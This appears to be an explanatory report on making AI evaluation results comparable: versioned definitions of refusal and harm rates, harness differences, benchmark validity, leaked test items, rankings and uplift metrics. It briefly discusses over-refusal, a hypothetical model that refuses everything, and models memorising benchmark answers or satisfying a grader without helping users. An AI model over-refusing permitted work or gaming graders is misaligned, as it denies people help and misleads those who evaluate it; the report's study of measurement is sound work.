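Evaluation Cards identify every score by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as listed by the company Artificial Analysis. These levels distinguish results that share only a name. But they don't record which harness was used, so the software has to flag differences in set-up separately.

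Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields empty, because earlier checklists took a lot of work and few people used them. Much of the information comes automatically from existing records, but the median benchmark's documentation is only 10.7% complete, and automatic collection can't replace a definition that nobody wrote down. A shorter set of required entries might work better than a long form, whether optional or compulsory. For a refusal rate, the set would need at least what counts as a refusal, the policy, the system, the grader and the change log.

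### Seeing a difference and removing it

Suppose two laboratories complete all twelve entries, and one reports 3% under version 1.1.0 while the other reports 8% under version 2.0.0. Readers can see that the two rates measure different things, but they can't tell which model over-refuses more. For that, they need both scores under the same definition, or enough data to recalculate one score under the other's definition.

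*Every Eval Ever* can help with this because it stores results for individual test items as well as summary scores. If the records include a label for each response, a reader can calculate either rate. If they include the responses themselves, the reader can also apply a different grader. Changing the harness still requires new runs.

Most existing standards and formats only show where evaluations differ. Reuel and colleagues classify STREAM, a reporting standard, as covering part of what a report should contain and none of the data from individual runs. They classify Inspect, the UK institute's open evaluation software, as a format for such data. In evaluation software, a task's version number identifies the test that produced a result. The International Network also recommends recording the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. These records help someone rerun an old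 test, but they don't convert its score into an equivalent score on a new test.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes another form of disclosure. Evaluators told NPR that they had no common rules about what a report should include, but several organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's disclosure for Astra shows that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can see that SecureBio had little time to draw out the model's abilities, but they can't calculate what it would have found with another 16 days.

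Other projects make results comparable by giving every model the same test. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, runs models on private datasets with common metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. MLCommons and METR do something similar for safety and time horizons, respectively. Results from all these projects stay comparable over time only if the organisers also number and link their own revisions.

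A separate NIST project, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives up some comparability to fit each organisation's needs. It presents a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment. A hospital that wants to know whether a system works on its wards may learn more from a customised test than from a standard one. But two hospitals that design different tests can't compare their results unless they share some tasks and score them the same way.

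### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to requiring versioned definitions for capability thresholds. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits companies that voluntarily sign the code to give every update of their safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The International Network notes that an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. To make a result reproducible, a company would have to record most of the twelve entries, but that alone would not ensure that this year's score could be compared with last year's.

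California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they define and assess capability thresholds. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

These duties apply more directly to the wording of a threshold than to the measurements behind it. A developer could replace the questions or grader it uses to judge whether a model has reached a threshold without changing the text of its framework. Neither the code nor the California law sets a standard refusal rate or harm rate, or requires a developer to reassess its previous models under a new threshold.

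### Who should own a definition?

Both the EU code and the California law leave developers in charge of their own thresholds. This is practical because a developer has the stored responses and can score them under old and new definitions. A developer is also the natural choice to maintain the definition of an over-refusal rate under its own policy. But it benefits from revisions that make its results look better, so its revisions should require an outside evaluator's approval, as in the sample specification.

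An independent evaluator can apply one definition to several companies, as METR does with time horizons, but it still depends on those companies for access. NPR reports that METR disclosed an incentive to keep relations cordial because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products for free. Limited access can also prevent an evaluator from following its own definition. If the definition requires 20 days of testing and a company allows four, the evaluator should report the result as a departure from the definition rather than hide the problem by shortening the requirement to four days.

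A government institute can hold private test items and bring companies together. The US centre at NIST has a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre worked with Scale on the private DualChem benchmark. But political priorities can change an institute's work. The US centre has recently changed its name, and the International Network, formerly a network of AI safety institutes, has shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. A government can also keep its definitions secret. Marcus (2026) claims in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government already uses a largely undisclosed framework to decide which frontier models companies may release.

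A formal standards body offers more continuity, but its procedures can be slow. NIST is trying to speed up the process by writing "zero drafts" with public input and passing them to a standards organisation. The first covers templates for public documentation of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Another, on testing, should fit with ISO and IEC standards, according to a 2025 NIST outline.

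Who owns each part could depend on how often it needs to change. A standards body could own the list of entries and the numbering rule, which should rarely change. An evaluator or government institute could own the shared definitions and private test items, which need revising more often. Developers could keep the metrics that depend on their own policies. Each owner should also deposit the old definitions and stored responses with a second organisation, under any confidentiality rules it needs, so that a successor can still link the series if the owner closes or changes its mission.

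## When does a fixed definition do more harm than good?

A numbered definition with an owner and a change log makes two scores comparable, but it doesn't make either score right. It also gives developers a fixed target, may favour models that happen to suit its set-up, and can preserve a concept that is still poorly understood. For some decisions, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

### Comparable and wrong

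Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the property it is said to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

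These figures depend partly on judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review.

One of its examples is the mathematics exam AIME, which forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME questions could score every model by the same rule and still fail to predict how the models handle larger numbers.

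Safety benchmarks seem to have a more serious problem, because benchmarks of the same concept often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks of the same concept mostly agreed, but benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had no correlation with others of the same kind, or a negative one. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

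BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore version BBQ perfectly and get a consistent series of scores that mostly shows its models getting better at reasoning.

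The best reply to this objection comes from the same study. Desai and colleagues could not always tell whether weak agreement meant that a benchmark was faulty or that "refusal" covers several different things, because benchmark authors describe their concepts so loosely. A precise definition makes this kind of error easier to find. The objection is therefore a good one against treating comparability as evidence of validity, but not against writing definitions down. Where a definition states what readers may conclude, it should cite evidence for that conclusion or say that there is none.

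Jo and Wilson (2026) go further in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, arguing that evaluators should begin with an explicit theory of what being capable means. An evaluator who reports average accuracy is already using a theory, in which every question is equally informative. Item response models, the family that includes the Rasch model, can weight questions by how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones. Suppose a test has five questions with a weight of 2 and five with a weight of 1. A model that answers only the higher-weighted questions correctly gets 10 points, and one that answers only the lower-weighted questions correctly gets 5. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has the higher estimated ability.

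Jo and Wilson also point out that theories borrowed from human testing treat mistakes as random, whereas an AI model may fail systematically on a particular wording of a question. If a benchmark fixes one wording for each question, repeated runs make the score estimate more precise but don't remove any distortion caused by the wording.

Broad claims such as "this model can do AI research" do mean little without a theory, but counting how many of 200 requests a system declines requires much less theory. Since Jo and Wilson hold that no theory is strictly better than the others, evaluators who waited for agreement would only leave their assumptions unstated for longer. It makes more sense to write the theory into the definition and revise both.

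A metric with a fixed definition can also become a worse measure of what people care about. Naam's adjusted figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* suggest that the length of real tasks models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time horizon implied. A benchmark that overstates real ability by a constant factor still gives the right trend, but if that factor is growing, the benchmark also overstates growth, even though its definition hasn't changed.

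### Targets, leaks and secret questions

argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, a machine learning researcher's summary of his conference talk, says that "once you declare your expectations and metrics, everything becomes optimization". SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose scores moved so much with the harness, shows what can happen next. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. An audit had found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the problems OpenAI examined, which were only some of the benchmark's 500. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce, for some tasks, the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement.

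OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July because roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

An owner can publish the definition but keep the test items secret and replace them regularly. This largely prevents models from memorising the answers, although running the test on a hosted model still sends the items to whoever hosts it. A developer can still use knowledge of the kind of task in a test to prepare its model, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call training on the test task. They show that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it malpractice. In the invented example below, a model starts with the same score on three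 tests of one skill.

| | Published items | Secret items | A different test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After memorising leaked answers | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| After training on similar tasks | 85% | 85% | 65% |

Comparing scores on published and secret items reveals the memorising but not the effect of the training, which raises both scores equally. Only the third test shows that most of the gain is specific to the format.

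Whether training on the task is a problem depends on what the score is used to claim. If a developer trains its model to answer the chemistry requests that its policy allows, over-refusal falls for real customers, which is the purpose of the metric. The score misleads only if readers draw a wider conclusion than the test items support, or if the model learns to satisfy the grader without giving users what they asked for.

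Secret, rotating items therefore solve most of the leakage problem but only part of the optimisation problem. Owners could also run small one-off tests, without announcing their subject or format, and keep them out of the main series. If scores rise on the main series but not on these surprise tests, the owner has reason to doubt the main series. Some tension will remain, because a detailed grading guide that lets outsiders check a refusal rate also shows developers exactly what to train for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues more generally, in Persuasion's *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, that the power of metrics and their drawbacks are "inextricably connected".

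### A standard score and a best-effort score

Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of tasks in a standard harness and 75% in the best harness its evaluators can build, while model B solves 65% and 68%. B scores higher in the standard harness, but A scores higher when each model runs in its own best harness, so an evaluator who publishes only one pair of scores determines which model looks better by choosing the harness.

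The evaluator can avoid this by publishing both scores under different names. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did something similar for training. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed with Kendall's τ:

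τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average agreement between benchmark rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend the ordinary score for judging whether a model is ready to deploy, and the score after extra training for judging what it could achieve with adaptation.

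Their method requires training data for each benchmark and permission to train the model, and they tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Excluding six benchmarks with anomalies, such as extra training that failed to help more than a fifth of the models, may also have made the agreement look stronger. But the distinction between the two scores doesn't depend on the exact size of the gain.

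A best-effort score needs its own definition, including a limit on engineering time and computing costs, or it will mostly measure how hard each evaluator tried. Picking the highest of several scores also exaggerates performance. If ten harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another, as the International Network advises, would prevent this.

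The complaint about common harnesses is a good reason to publish more than one score, but not to abandon fixed definitions. The standard score is better for tracking progress. For capability thresholds, developers should rely on the best-effort score, because a harness that fails to elicit an ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

### When is a ranking enough?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt suggests, more radically, trusting the ranking of models but not their scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book, quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets private, but they put them online and competed on them for years.

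In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt explains that model rankings carried over from one image dataset to another, but accuracy figures didn't, even when the datasets were similar. The order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matched their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same order again. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. If so, a new harness that raised every model's score but kept their order would do little damage.

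But Hardt's essay doesn't extend this to current language model benchmarks. Developers train these models on different and often undisclosed data, so some models are better prepared for a given test. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, so the order of two models can depend on how an irrelevant third model performs. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. The leaderboard then adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B leads, although neither model has changed.

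Recent results suggest that rankings are much less stable between models with similar scores than between models with very different ones. On *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, changes in test conditions shifted scores substantially but left the overall order stable, with some movement among similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with different prompt wordings. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models, but some models moved by up to seven places because so many had nearly equal scores.

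A buyer who wants the best available model may need only a ranking. Rankings also suit capability scores whose units mean little. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* finds this weakness in most benchmarks. But a harm rate has a natural unit, such as conversations. Three models with harm rates of 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03% have the same ranking as three with 1%, 2% and 3%. In a million conversations, the safest model in the first group would produce 100 harmful ones and the safest in the second would produce 10,000.

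A ranking can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because all the ranked models may be below it or all may be above it. A ranking can help once someone has established where one model stands relative to the threshold. If experts have established that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and a new model reliably does better at that same task, the new one has crossed the threshold too, though this conclusion depends on the experts' finding about the first model.

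The size of a difference matters even when the ranking is stable. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that leaving any one AI model out of the calculation barely changed the order of test items by difficulty, but warned that its statistical model's predictions depend on the numerical gap between ability and difficulty. In the Rasch model, widening that gap from 1 unit to 2 raises the chance of success from 73% to 88%. The argument for rankings is also weakest for safety, where Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same purpose often produce different rankings.

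### Freezing a poor concept

A definition fixed too early can replace the idea it was supposed to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers often treat benchmarks such as ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE as definitions of the task itself, and then make claims about general ability that a finite set of examples can't support.

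The same could easily have happened with refusal. If a regulator had made refusal of harmful requests the official measure of safety before anyone measured over-refusal, a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because the existing benchmarks couldn't detect excessive caution. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks give different results, which they couldn't have discovered if researchers had built only one.

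An official definition can also impose one group's view of harm. One country's standard might classify frank advice to a teenager about contraception as harmful, while a clinic elsewhere would say that withholding it is harmful. Once companies have trained models and built filters around the standard, people who disagree with it have to argue for an expensive change.

Defenders of early definitions can appeal to Chang's account of epistemic iteration, in which people improve a concept by using it and correcting it. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for a good definition before measuring anything, because people have to use a worse one first. This is a strong argument, but people need some sign that a concept is wrong before they correct it. Thermometer makers could see when their instruments disagreed, whereas a company can use a poor definition of harm for years without noticing a problem,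 unless it keeps checking the definition against complaints, incidents and the judgement of the people affected.

A proposal for measuring uplift shows what early use can reveal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that AI companies measure the help their models give to would-be attackers in incompatible ways. They propose a common metric:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

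An uplift ratio, which divides the average result with AI by the average without it, needs a scale with a meaningful zero, such as the share of novices who complete a task. One proposal is that studies should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift of safety concern, for example a factor of 5, and that the ratio can be used with any underlying measure, including subjective quality scores. But the ratio of such scores depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose graders rate novices' plans from 1 to 10, and the average is 2 without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 3. If the graders had labelled the same ten levels 0 to 9, the averages would be 1 and 5 and the uplift would be 5, although the plans would be identical.

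Laboratories that tried the ratio voluntarily would probably notice within a few studies that it depends on how graders number the scale, and they would fix it in a second version. If a law had already set the limit at 5, a company could pass or fail because of that numbering.

The need to iterate on definitions is a reason to write them early, but not to make them compulsory early. While a concept is immature, evaluators should run two or three rival definitions on the same responses and publish all the results. They should also keep each rater's labels, so that someone with a different view of harm can recalculate the rate. An official definition should have an expiry date, so that its owner has to defend or replace it.

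### Which decisions need a fixed definition?

A fixed definition can narrow the search too soon when a decision depends on whether something exists that nobody has described yet. Decisions that depend on the difference between two figures usually do need one.

| Decision | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did an update make a product refuse more allowed requests? | Fixed definition | A change in grading could look like a change in the model |
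| Has a harm rate fallen since last year? | Fixed definition, with the old responses kept | The difference may be smaller than the effect of a new grader |
| Which of two products should a hospital buy? | One test for both, used once | The products need equal treatment, but the hospital doesn't need a long series |
| Has a model crossed a capability threshold? | Fixed definition and open-ended investigation | A model may have a dangerous ability that the standard tests miss |
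| What new harms are users encountering? | Open-ended investigation | A classifier finds only what someone designed it to find |
| Is "caution" a single property? | Several rival definitions | One official metric would hide the disagreement |

Capability thresholds need both fixed tests and free exploration. If an investigator gets a model to complete a dangerous task that the standard tests never included, the developer shouldn't ignore the result just because it came from outside the definition. But if a week of free exploration finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability unless others know what the investigators tried and how hard. Fixed tests provide that record, and a written threshold prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that a demonstrated ability doesn't count.

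Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies with human participants can take months while new models appear far more often, so policymakers could be regulating "yesterday's threat landscape". They suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is high. This would be quick, but it relies on benchmark scores continuing to predict uplift as they did for earlier models, which is most likely to fail for a model with a new kind of ability. Developers should therefore also send some models with unremarkable predicted uplift to investigators who are free to depart from the standard tests.
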